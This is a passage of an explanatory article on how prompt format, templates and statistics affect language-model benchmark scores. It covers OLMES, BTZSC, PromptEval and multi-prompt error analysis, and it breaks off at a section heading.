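On ARC-Challenge, Mistral-7B scores 22 points lower with the cloze formulation than with letters, while Falcon-7B scores 14 points lower with letters than with cloze. Neither developer had much reason to accept the other's preferred format. Biderman and colleagues suspect that Mistral and Meta used letters for their published ARC-Challenge scores, because only that format gave results consistent with some of those scores. As far as they know, the technical reports didn't mention this.

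### OLMES, decision by decision

Gu and colleagues thought that developers had ignored earlier standards partly because nobody had explained the choices behind them, so they explained each decision in OLMES, their standard for ten multiple-choice tests. They based their decisions on earlier research and on their own runs with 15 base models. All OLMES scores are 5-shot.

The test items come from the official test split if its answers are public, and otherwise from the validation split. If a split has more than 1,500 items, the tester uses a fixed random sample of 1,000, except on MMLU, where the tester uses all 14,042 questions. Gu and colleagues argue that more items would add little, because prompt format and other choices cause more variation than sampling does. Everyone uses the same 1,000 items, which makes the score repeatable but doesn't remove the sampling error, so a sample that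 happens to suit one model will favour it in every run.

The prompt puts "Question:" before each question and "Answer:" after it, which makes the task clear without a long instruction. Three tests have their own wording. PIQA, for example, asks how to achieve something, so its prompt starts with "Goal:". The answer options are labelled A, B, C and so on, with a space before each letter. Many models use one token for a letter at the start of a line and another for the same letter after a space, so the added space makes the "B" in front of an option the same token as the "B" after "Answer:".

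Every prompt for a test contains the same five solved examples, which Gu and colleagues picked by hand from the training set. The Open LLM Leaderboard had drawn its examples at random, using 25 for ARC-Challenge and 10 for HellaSwag. Picking by hand avoids faulty examples and sets with lopsided answers, such as four As and one B. Gu and colleagues used only five because earlier work had found little benefit from more, and because longer prompts take more computing power.

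For the cloze formulation, each test has its own normalisation rule:

| Rule | Tests | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PMI | ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA | the options often contain unusual words |
| Per character | ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa, MMLU | it gave the best or nearly the best scores and is cheap to compute |
| None | BoolQ, WinoGrande | the BoolQ answers are single tokens, and the WinoGrande options have identical endings |

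These rules rarely lower a model's score by much. On each test, the 15 models scored on average at most 1.1 points less than they would have with the best rule for each model, although the largest losses for a single model were over 4 points. Gu and colleagues rejected dividing by the number of characters on BoolQ, even though it would have raised several scores, because the gain came only from "yes" being a letter longer than "no".

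Testers run every model in both formulations and keep the better score for each test. The better formulation depends on how strong the model is, so keeping the better score lets one standard cover small and large models, and a single model throughout its training.

OLMES also specifies details that most papers omit, such as the blank line between examples, the maximum prompt length and the special token that some models need at the start of the prompt.

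Two carefully documented standards can still differ in how they compute a score. OLMES computes a model's MMLU score as the average over the 57 subjects, so that a subject with few questions counts as much as one with many. Biderman and colleagues say the correct score is the average over all questions, because the official MMLU program computes it that way. They warn that the choice can change the score by several points. For the 15 models in OLMES, the difference was at most 1.6 points.

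### How much OLMES depends on its own choices

Gu and colleagues tested how much their scores depend on the exact prompt. They ran five base models on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and PIQA with the standard prompt and three variants, which changed the wording slightly, replaced three of the five examples, or did both. The average score across the four versions was never more than 1.4 points from the standard score, but including the standard score in that average makes the difference look smaller. The largest change under a single variant was 2.8 points, for Pythia-1B on OpenBookQA.

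The ranking was also stable, and only one of the 30 comparisons between two models on a test changed direction. The exception was on ARC-Easy, where Gemma2-2B led Llama2-7B by 0.3 points under the standard prompt but trailed it by 1.6 points when both the wording and the examples changed. All of these variants follow the same general recipe, so the check doesn't show what would happen under a protocol based on different principles.

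Keeping the better of two scores can favour some models over others. The next table gives averages over the ten tests for two base models:

| Model | Letters | Cloze | Mean of both | Better score on each test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 67.8 | 71.4 | 69.6 | 74.0 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 75.5 |

OLMo-7B-0424 scores 1.5 points higher than Llama2-13B under OLMES, which uses the better of each model's two formulation scores, but 1.1 points lower if the two are averaged. The OLMES rule helps OLMo because its scores depend more on the formulation. On Social IQa, a test about everyday social situations, OLMo scores 76.1 with letters and 54.9 with cloze, while Llama2-13B scores 65.9 and 63.6. The Allen Institute for AI developed both OLMo and OLMES, so its rule benefits its own model. The rule is still reasonable, because averaging would penalize models that answer well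 in cloze form but can't yet use letters. Falcon-7B, for example, would fall from 66.9 to 50.3, far below the much smaller StableLM2-1.6B.

The better of two scores is also slightly too high on average, because it is more likely to have benefited from chance. If both formulations suit a model equally well and their random errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the higher score exceeds the true one by an average of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. For a model with 80 per cent accuracy on 1,000 items, σ is about 1.3 points, so the excess is about 0.7 points. The excess should be smaller in practice, because both runs use the same questions, and it disappears if one formulation is clearly better.

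No protocol of this kind can show whether a high score reflects general ability or training on similar questions. OLMo-7B-0424 scores 85.8 on CommonsenseQA, while Llama3-70B, which is ten times larger, scores 83.2. Yet OLMo-7B-0424 trails Llama3-70B by 12.9 points over all ten tests. OLMo's training data may have contained material similar to CommonsenseQA.

OLMES is also limited to base models on few-shot multiple-choice tests. Gu and colleagues leave written answers, step-by-step reasoning and chat-model prompts to future work. OLMES is therefore little help in predicting how well an instruction-tuned model will classify news stories without examples.

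### BTZSC, a protocol for zero-shot classification

In BTZSC, Aarab tested 38 models zero-shot on 22 English datasets with 2 to 77 classes each. Eleven datasets test topic classification, six sentiment, three intent (what a user wants) and two emotion.

Aarab gives the models short descriptions instead of bare class names, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive" for Amazon reviews. He took the descriptions from an earlier project and did not adapt them to any of the models. He computes macro-F1 for each dataset and averages the results, so every dataset has equal weight regardless of size.

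A language model is only one way to classify text without training examples, and BTZSC compares five:

| Kind of model | How it chooses a label | Best model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base encoder (3 tested) | compares vectors for the text and each description, without training for such comparisons | BERT-large | 0.30 |
| NLI cross-encoder (11) | judges whether the text implies each description | DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.60 |
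| Embedding model (11) | compares vectors, after training to place related texts close together | gte-large-en-v1.5 | 0.62 |
| Instruction-tuned language model (7) | picks a letter from a list of descriptions | Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 0.67 |
| Reranker (6) | rates how relevant each description is to the text | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.72 |

(NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another. Rerankers are normally used to sort search results.)

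Most strong models do very well on sentiment, but none scores above 0.51 on emotion. The embedding models offer the best combination of speed and accuracy. The best one has about 430 million parameters and still comes within 5 points of Mistral-Nemo.

Aarab was interested in fast and cheap systems, so he left out language models with more than about 12 billion parameters. The seven he tested date from 2024 and 2025. The best score among them, 0.67, therefore doesn't measure what language models can do at zero-shot classification today.

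The conditions also differed between kinds of model. Aarab ran the main embedding models with the instructions and prefixes that their developers recommend, but gave all seven language models the same simple template. The template labels each description with a single character, asks for exactly one letter and ends with "Answer: The correct option is letter". The program then picks the character with the highest probability as the next token. It doesn't correct for a model's preference for certain letters, and it doesn't let models write out an answer or reason first.

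Other zero-shot benchmarks use different protocols from BTZSC. *Global PIQA* has instruction-tuned models write their answers, and *KMMMU* uses a language model to judge answers. The models tested in BTZSC could have scored differently under either method.

### Ability or fit to the format?

The next table averages Aarab's scores by the number of classes in a dataset, which shows where the models differ:

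| Model | 2 classes (13 datasets) | 3 to 10 classes (4) | 21 to 77 classes (5) | All 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| gte-large-en-v1.5 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

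The best reranker does no better than the two best language models on datasets with only two classes. Its lead comes from the other nine datasets, mostly the five with more than 20 classes. On those five, even the small embedding model beats every language model.

On Banking77, a set of questions to a bank, none of the seven language models scored above 0.42, while all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an embedding model with 23 million parameters, scored 0.43. The answer format may explain part of this result. The prompt asks for a letter, but the dataset has 77 classes and the English alphabet has only 52 upper- and lower-case letters, so some options must have had another character. A language model also has to find the right description in a long list and then produce its arbitrary symbol.

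Qwen3-Reranker avoids the list. It gets one description at a time, and the program compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the answer:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A general preference for "yes" raises the scores of all labels, so it has little effect on which label scores highest. Asking about each label separately takes 77 model runs for each Banking77 item instead of one. The reranker has had extra training for this kind of judgment, so the comparison doesn't show how well Qwen3-8B would do with the same yes-or-no questions.

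The format may matter even more for the gap between Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The two are almost the same size but score 0.65 and 0.43 overall. Aarab suggests that differences in instruction tuning and in the underlying models are responsible. But the gap is 29 points on datasets with two classes and only 4 points on those with more than 20. On Banking77, where random guessing would score about 0.01, Phi-4-mini leads by 0.42 to 0.37. Yet on IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews, it scores only 0.56, compared with 0.92 for Qwen3-4B.

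Phi-4-mini can tell 77 kinds of banking question apart, so it should be able to recognise a favourable film review. On IMDB, however, its accuracy is only 0.61, with an average recall of 0.60 and an average precision of 0.69. If the two classes are about equal in size, these numbers fit a model that gives the same answer to roughly five reviews out of six. A strong preference for one of the two answer letters would produce this pattern.

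Another possible cause is a missing space before the option letter. OLMES includes this space. After "The correct option is letter", the natural continuation is a space and then the letter, which many models treat as a single token. Aarab describes looking up the token for each option character but doesn't mention the space. If the program looked up the letter without it, the probabilities could be misleading, more so for some models than for others.

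These explanations are inferences from the scores, because Aarab did not test them. A tester could check them by reversing the order of the options, calibrating the letter probabilities or reading the models' written answers. If Phi-4-mini's two-class scores rose sharply, much of its 22-point deficit would be due to the format. If they hardly changed, Aarab's explanation would be much more plausible. Until then, the scores can help someone who plans to use this template choose a model, but they don't establish which model is the better classifier.

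### Other datasets and other averages

Aarab checked whether his results depend on the choice of datasets by running the models on eight English datasets from MTEB, a large benchmark for embedding models. MTEB normally trains a small classifier on labelled examples, so its published classification scores are not zero-shot. Aarab used his own zero-shot protocol instead.

The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.69, so about 85 per cent of model pairs kept their order. But three of the eight datasets, IMDB, Banking77 and the intent part of MASSIVE (requests to a voice assistant), are also in BTZSC, so some of the agreement is automatic. Because the check used the same templates and scoring rules, it shows how the ranking changes with the data but can't reveal a fault in the protocol, such as a template that works poorly for Phi-4-mini.

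Agreement was weaker within some kinds of model. The rerankers kept almost exactly the same order, but among the embedding models tau was only 0.31, so about a third of pairs switched order. Small differences near the top of the list are therefore not a reliable basis for choosing an embedding model.

The best language model beats the best embedding model on BTZSC, 0.67 to 0.62, but loses on the MTEB datasets, 0.62 to 0.67. This may be partly because Banking77 and the MASSIVE intent data, which have many classes, make up a quarter of the MTEB average but only an eleventh of the BTZSC average.

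The same predictions can rank models differently if the tester averages the scores differently. Half of the BTZSC datasets count as topic classification, so topic classification gets half the weight in a simple average over datasets. Four of these datasets come from the same collection of Wikipedia comments, labelled for insults, obscenity, threats and general toxicity, and Mistral-Nemo does well on all four. If topic, sentiment, intent and emotion each count for a quarter of the total, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen3-8B score about 0.59, and two embedding models, e5-mistral-7b-instruct and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, then lead them with about 0.61. Both averages are reasonable, but the one over datasets is more relevant to detecting abuse, and the one over task types is more relevant to sorting customer requests.

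A fixed protocol makes results repeatable but doesn't make them informative, and some datasets may not belong in the average. In TrueTeacher, which BTZSC counts as topic classification, models judge whether a summary is consistent with its source. Qwen3-8B scores 0.34 on it, about what a model would get by giving every item the same label. Gemma 3 270M, the smallest language model in the study, scores 0.44.

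Qwen3-Reranker-8B's first place is much more secure. It leads by at least 4 points under both ways of averaging and on the MTEB datasets.

### When a standard becomes a target

People can also optimise their models for a public standard. Biderman and colleagues report that some users of the Open LLM Leaderboard fine-tuned their models to match its format, including the separator tokens in a particular version of the harness. This fine-tuning raises a model's leaderboard score without adding to its knowledge.

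A cruder way to raise a score is to train on the test items themselves. For *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers deliberately built "cheating" models by training them on the test sets of all ten tasks in HELM-lite, a smaller version of HELM. This was possible because the test sets are public, which they must be for others to reproduce scores independently. Fixing the prompt and the scoring rule does not prevent this kind of cheating.

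A standard can mislead researchers even when nobody cheats. EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on the Pile, a text collection it had assembled itself. Biderman and colleagues found that the model scored 72.4 per cent on ARC-Easy with the cloze formulation and 26.5 per cent, barely above guessing, with letters. The model looked promising because the cloze formulation was the usual one at the time. Biderman and colleagues write that if GPT-3's developers had made letters the standard in 2020, their own team might well have concluded that the Pile was worthless and wasted many hours of work and computing time on the wrong problem.

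## How many prompts does a fair comparison need?

Standards such as HELM and OLMES normally use one prompt template per test. A tester can run the test with several templates to find out how the models would rank under each. The number needed depends on how much scores vary between templates and how small a lead the tester wants to confirm.

### Twenty models and thousands of paraphrases

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) used about 6.5 million answers to measure how much the wording of the instruction matters. They tested 16 open instruction-tuned models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, and ran a smaller experiment on four OpenAI models. Of the 39 tasks, 10 came from LMENTRY (very simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter), 15 from BIG-bench Hard and 14 from BIG-bench Lite.

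For LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard, GPT-3.5 paraphrased the original instructions in three ways. It reworded them directly, described the task and then wrote new instructions from the description, or split the work into three separate requests and also used sample inputs and outputs. A member of the team read all the paraphrases and kept 90 per cent for LMENTRY and 84 per cent for BIG-bench Hard, about 4,400 in total. For BIG-bench Lite, the team used 7 to 12 templates per task that other researchers had written by hand after the models were trained, so the models could not have seen them.

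Each paraphrase ran on 100 test items. The prompts were zero-shot, although those for BIG-bench Hard included an example of the answer format. To compare the rankings, Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's *W*. If *m* templates each rank *n* models, *Rᵢ* is the sum of model *i*'s ranks and *R̄* is the mean of these sums, then

W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m² × (n³ − n))

*W* is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every template and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. With many templates, *W* nearly equals the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings.

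| Collection | Templates | Kendall's W, lowest to highest task |
|---|---|---|
| LMENTRY | automatic paraphrases | 0.27 to 0.54 |
| BIG-bench Hard | automatic paraphrases, with a format example | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| BIG-bench Lite | written by hand | 0.32 to 0.91 |

On 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, most pairs of models switched order between at least two templates (a negative Kendall's tau). On a BIG-bench Hard task, T0pp, an 11-billion-parameter model, came first under one template and ninth of eleven under another. These are the most extreme cases among thousands of template pairs per task. Replacing the single word "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

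Part of this instability probably comes from the scoring. On BIG-bench Hard, answers had to match the expected text exactly, but the prompts showed the format, and rankings agreed better than on LMENTRY. The format example may not be the cause, because the tasks and the number of models also differed. Still, the pattern fits what Hua and colleagues found, that much prompt sensitivity disappears when a judge reads the answers.

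The benchmarks' original instructions were also unrepresentative. On LMENTRY, the OpenAI models scored higher with the original wording than with the average paraphrase in 72.5 per cent of cases. For davinci, the oldest of the four, the advantage averaged 21 points.

### Average, best prompt or a combination

Mizrahi and colleagues proposed three ways to summarize a model's scores over many templates, each for a different user:

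| Measure | Definition | Intended user |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | mean score over all templates | a developer presenting a new model |
| Maximum performance | score under the best template | someone building one application with a fixed prompt |
| Combined performance score | maximum × (1 − (maximum − average)) | someone choosing a model for many tasks, such as a general chatbot |

The term in brackets in the last row, called saturation, is 1 if every template works equally well and falls as the average drops further below the maximum. On an LMENTRY task about rhymes, Falcon-7B had a maximum of 0.74 but an average of 0.17, so its combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.32. Across LMENTRY, models built on LLaMA were competitive with those built on Google's T5 on maximum score but tended to fall behind on average score, because many paraphrases gave them extremely low scores.

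The highest score among many templates is partly luck. If 200 templates all have a true accuracy of 0.50 and each runs on its own random sample of 100 items, the highest score will average about 0.64. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the top-scoring template on new items.

The average is less sensitive to faulty paraphrases. When Mizrahi and colleagues put the rejected paraphrases back, the model rankings hardly changed under any of the three measures, with an average Kendall's tau of about 0.95 or more. They left out one task, which seems to have had a faulty scoring script. A tester may therefore be able to skip the manual check if the pool is large and all the models get the same templates.

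### The error from a single prompt

A simple calculation shows what extra templates can achieve. Suppose a model answers about 80 per cent of 1,000 items correctly. The standard error from sampling the items is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

Suppose its score also varies between templates with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the two sources of error are independent, their variances add up. The sampling variance is 1.6 (in squared percentage points) and the variance between templates is 3² = 9. For *k* templates on the same items, the total is

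total error = √(1.6 + 9/k)

| Templates | Total error, in points | 95 per cent margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | ±6.4 |
| 3 | 2.1 | ±4.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | ±3.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |
| 100 | 1.3 | ±2.5 |

The first few templates account for most of the reduction in error. Adding test items instead of templates hardly helps, since a score from a single template on 10,000 items would still have an error of 3.0 points.

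The calculation assumes that the items and templates are random samples of the questions and prompts of interest. It also assumes that a template shifts the score by the same amount whichever items the tester draws. If templates also change which items the model gets right, averaging over templates removes some of the sampling error, and 1.6 points is slightly too high for ten templates.

The 3 points are only an example. With judged answers and full instructions, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.5 points between templates. Using ten templates instead of one would then reduce the total error only from 1.4 points to 1.3, which hardly justifies the extra runs. When Seleznyov and colleagues scored Qwen 2.5 7B's answers by exact match, the standard deviation was about 7 points, and ten templates would reduce the error from 7.1 points to 2.5. A small trial with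 a handful of templates can give the tester a rough idea of the spread.

Some errors remain no matter how many templates the tester uses. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random variation, which averaging reduces, from the effects of fixed choices such as the scoring method. If an extraction program misses 5 per cent of a model's correct answers under every template, the average score will also be 5 per cent too low.

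### Comparing two models on the same prompts

If a tester runs two models on different items and templates, the variances of the two scores add, so the difference is less certain than either score. Using the same items for both helps because models tend to get the same questions wrong. An unusually difficult sample then lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap between them. Using the same templates also helps, but only if templates that suit one model tend to suit the other.

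The next table continues the example with two models whose errors are the same size. It shows the standard error of the difference between their scores, in points. When both models answer the same items, their sampling errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Templates | Nothing shared | Items and templates shared, template preferences unrelated | Items and templates shared, preferences correlated at 0.5 |
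|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The middle column seems more realistic than the last. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates and found no set of templates that worked best across models. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) reports only weak correlations between most pairs of the six models that rated texts with 58 prompts.

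If the two models' template preferences are unrelated, an observed lead must be about 8.7 points to be significant at the 95 per cent level with one template, and 3.6 points with ten. A lead of 5 points needs 4 templates to reach significance, and a lead of 3 points needs 25. A lead of 2 points can't reach significance with any number of templates, because the sampling error from 1,000 items is too large. These numbers assume that the tester knows the spread between templates. Estimating it from only four templates would add uncertainty.

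Treating every answer as independent is a common mistake that understates the error. Ten templates on 1,000 items produce 10,000 answers, and the usual formula would give an error of 0.4 points instead of 1.6. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) warns against this and describes an alternative, which is to compute the difference between two models separately for each template and run a t-test on those differences, so that the sample size is the number of templates.

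Some new benchmarks still report only the error from sampling items. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, resamples its items 2,000 times to compute confidence intervals but explicitly excludes variation between prompts.

### The cost of testing every combination

Most experiments change one feature of the prompt at a time. In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) varied five together: 6 kinds of symbol in front of the options, 7 separators between them, 6 orders of the options, 13 wordings of the instruction, and either no solved examples or five. That makes 6 × 7 × 6 × 13 × 2 = 6,552 versions of each question. They took 100 questions from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets, including the subjects of MMLU, and published more than 250 million outputs from small open Llama, OLMo and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

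Each of the five features affected accuracy even after averaging over the other four. The choice of wording alone changed Mistral 7B's accuracy by 8 points. Solved examples narrowed the range of scores in most datasets, but the 5-shot range often still exceeded 20 points.

The most striking result is OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, which ranged from 1 to 99 per cent. The order of the options probably explains this range more than the wording does. One of the six orders always puts the correct answer first, which exaggerates the effect of a model's preference for certain positions. The same thing happened when Alzahrani and colleagues put every correct MMLU answer under the same letter.

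Habba and colleagues also used the data to simulate the search for a good zero-shot prompt. Picking the best prompt among those tried became reliable only after tens of millions of runs. With fewer runs, it worked better to find the value of each feature, such as the separator or the wording, that scored best on average, and then combine those values. Each average covers many prompts, so luck affects it less.

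The experiment took about 5,000 GPU hours and would cost more than $25,000 on a commercial cloud service. Few testers can afford to run it for every new model, and they don't need to if they only want the average or the rough distribution of scores.

### PromptEval: estimating scores for prompts that hardly ran

Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval to estimate a model's scores under a large set of templates from a small share of the possible runs. It adapts a method from educational testing for estimating the ability of students who answered different questions, and treats the templates as the students.

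In its simplest form, each template *i* has a quality θᵢ and each test item *j* a difficulty βⱼ. The probability of a correct answer follows the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

A template of quality 1.5 gives a probability of 0.73 on an item of difficulty 0.5, and a template of quality 0.5 gives 0.50. PromptEval proceeds in four steps:

1. It picks a template with the fewest runs so far, pairs it with one of the least-used items and runs the model. It repeats this until the budget is spent, so that all templates and items get about equal use.
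2. It estimates the qualities and difficulties that best fit the right and wrong answers.
3. It uses them to predict the result for every combination that did not run.
4. It averages the real and predicted results for each template, which gives one estimated score per template.

More elaborate versions also use features of the template, such as its line breaks or a numerical summary of its meaning, so that a result for one template improves the estimates for similar ones.

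On MMLU, an evaluation budget equal to two ordinary single-template runs was enough to estimate the distribution of scores across 100 templates accurately, even though each template was tested on only about 2 per cent of the questions. The median score was the easiest to estimate, while scores for the best and worst templates needed more runs. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest treating the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get.

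Their MMLU data also show that a broad test needs fewer templates than a narrow one. Within a single subject, the best and worst of the 100 templates differed by about 10 points on average for most models. These differences largely cancelled out over all 57 subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. Someone ranking models on law questions alone therefore has much more reason to vary the prompt.

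The same method works for an LLM judge's prompts. Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 100 versions of a judging prompt and had it assess four models of similar ability. Their ranking changed in 36 per cent of the versions.

The simple model assumes that a better template improves the odds of a correct answer on every item, but a real template can help with one question and hurt with another. PromptEval's estimates still came close to the full results on three benchmarks, probably because many of these effects cancel out in an average.

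### A different prompt for every item

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, propose a simpler design in which the tester draws a new template for each item instead of using one for the whole run. A template that suits the model then raises its chances on only a few items, and templates that don't suit it offset the gain on others. In the earlier example, a single run over 1,000 items with a large pool of templates would have a total error of about 1.3 points, as low as that of 100 full runs.

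Mizrahi and colleagues had already used this idea to estimate the average performance of the OpenAI models cheaply. They drew a random paraphrase for each item and repeated the procedure 20 times.

Li and colleagues varied the task description, the layout, the option labels and the solved examples. Because their prompts included solved examples, their results are few-shot. Their method needed about 3 runs to bring the standard deviation of the average score down to 2 points, compared with about 6.5 runs when each run used a fixed setting and only one feature changed between runs. The saving comes from both varying the settings within a run and varying more features. It is smaller than in the calculation above partly because their tests used only 100 items per dataset or subset, too few for the effects of different settings to cancel out in one run.

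They also calculated how often chance would reverse the order of two models. If the true difference is δ, the scores have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, and ρ is the correlation between them, the probability is

P(reversal) = Φ(−|δ| / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a true lead of 2 points and standard deviations of 3, the weaker model comes out ahead 32 per cent of the time if ρ is 0, and 25 per cent if ρ is 0.5. In a few-shot comparison, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-72B even had a clearly negative correlation: examples that helped one tended to hurt the other. Randomizing all four features for each item lowered the average probability of a reversal by 12 to 32 per cent, depending on the benchmark.

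Over eight runs with different solved examples, scores also varied for the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, by 7 to 12 points on three benchmarks. Li and colleagues report that the best and worst runs always differed significantly, but this is weak evidence because the two most extreme of eight runs will often look significantly different by chance.

Randomizing the template by item gives a good estimate of the average score but no reliable score for any particular template. A tester who needs to know how badly the model does under poor prompts has to use PromptEval or full runs.

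### Running the same prompt again

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on GPQA-Diamond, asking every question 100 times with each of several zero-shot prompts. Even at temperature 0, the answers to a question often varied.

Both models did best when only a simple majority of the 100 answers had to be right. When all 100 had to be right, most combinations of model and prompt barely beat random guessing. The strict standard suits tasks where no error is acceptable, while the majority standard suits a user who asks repeatedly and takes the most common answer.

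Meincke and colleagues also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". On some questions, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by up to 60 points, in either direction. With 100 answers per prompt, chance can't explain a gap that large. Over the whole test, the gains and losses balanced out. In *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025), the same team found no reliable way to predict which questions a prompt would help with.

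Repeated runs are needed to separate the effect of the prompt from the noise between runs. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variance of right and wrong answers into item difficulty, the effect of the prompt and the noise between runs. It uses only one run of each item per prompt, so its estimate of the prompt's effect includes the noise and is an upper limit.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a rule for choosing how many times to repeat each item. The tester runs 100 items ten times each, then computes the variance between answers to the same item, averaged over the items, and the variance between the items' average scores. There are enough repeats when the first variance, divided by the number of repeats, is much smaller than the second.

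Suppose a model always answers half of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions correctly and has an even chance on each of the rest. The average variance within a question is 0.125, and the variance between questions is 0.0625. The standard error of the model's score is 3.1 points for one run and 1.9 points for the average of ten runs. More runs can't reduce it below 1.8 points, because the test has only 198 questions.

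For most comparisons, noise between runs matters less than the choice of items and models. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), differences between whole runs explained only about 1 per cent of the variance in results. But about a quarter of the variance remained unexplained, and some of that may come from answers that changed between runs without affecting the total score.

### Mixed models for 22 frontier models

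Questions, prompts and runs all add error, and a statistical model can estimate the error from several of these sources together. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend generalised linear mixed models for this in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Such a model resembles the Rasch model in PromptEval, but it estimates a language model's ability instead of a template's quality. It also treats question difficulties as random draws from a common distribution, so it can estimate how the language model would do on similar questions outside the test.

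Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which covers all questions of the same kind. With ten templates, the error in generalised accuracy is 1.6 points, including the sampling error of 1.3 points. If the claim is only about these 1,000 items, there is no sampling error and the total falls to 0.9 points.

They applied the method to 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test. The estimates of generalised accuracy were close to simple averages, but the confidence intervals were narrower. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a lead on GPQA-Diamond may be real for its 198 questions but weak evidence of a lead on other science questions.

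The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two BIG-bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83 per cent. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. When judging whether arguments were logically valid, they were less consistent on each question, but their performance varied less between questions. Repeating each question more times would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the second score more than in the first.

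A tester can include the prompt as another random effect in the same kind of model. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, for example about how difficulty is distributed, which the tester has to check against the data.

### Cost, real use and bad prompts

Running every template on every item is expensive. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated that their full set of tests would cost thousands of dollars on GPT-4 alone, and models that reason at length write far more text per answer. A tester can use several templates without adding runs by dividing the items among them. Splitting 1,000 items among ten templates takes as many runs as using one template for all of them, and in the earlier example it lowers the total error from 3.3 to 1.6 points. Writing and checking the templates takes some work, but the tester can reuse them for every model.

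It is harder to know whether a set of paraphrases represents real use. Mizrahi and colleagues generated all their automatic paraphrases with GPT-3.5, starting from the benchmark's own instruction. Li and colleagues argue that varied settings come closer to what users experience than a fixed one, but they did not sample their settings from users either. Adding paraphrases from the same source makes the average score more precise but does not bring it closer to the average over users' prompts. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is now choosing the set of templates rather than a single template.

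A company that sorts customer messages with one fixed prompt has an easier task, because it can test a few candidate prompts on its own messages and ignore all other prompts. For a chatbot, the best sample of prompts would be instructions that real users have typed.

The choice of summary also determines how much bad prompts count. Suppose model A scores 80 per cent with all ten templates, while model B scores 84 with eight of them and 40 with the other two:

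| Summary | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 80.0 | 75.2 | A |
| Median | 80.0 | 84.0 | B |
| Best template | 80.0 | 84.0 | B |
| Combined score | 80.0 | 76.6 | A |

Whether the two bad results should count depends on why model B failed. If those templates don't list the permitted labels, they set a different task, and the tester should remove them for both models. *Hidden Measurement Error* requires all variants to keep the same task, test content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. The tester should apply such a rule before seeing any scores, because removing templates afterwards makes it easy to favour one model. If the two templates are clear and model B still fails, the failures should count for anyone whose users write their own prompts, but a developer who will use one of the other eight templates can ignore them.

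## Should every model get the same prompt, and what must be reported?

A tester who averages over ten templates still has to decide whether every model should get the same ten. Identical prompts keep the conditions equal, but their wording may suit one model better than another. Tuning the prompt for each model avoids this problem, but the scores then depend partly on how much work the tester spent on each one.

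### One prompt for all, or one for each model

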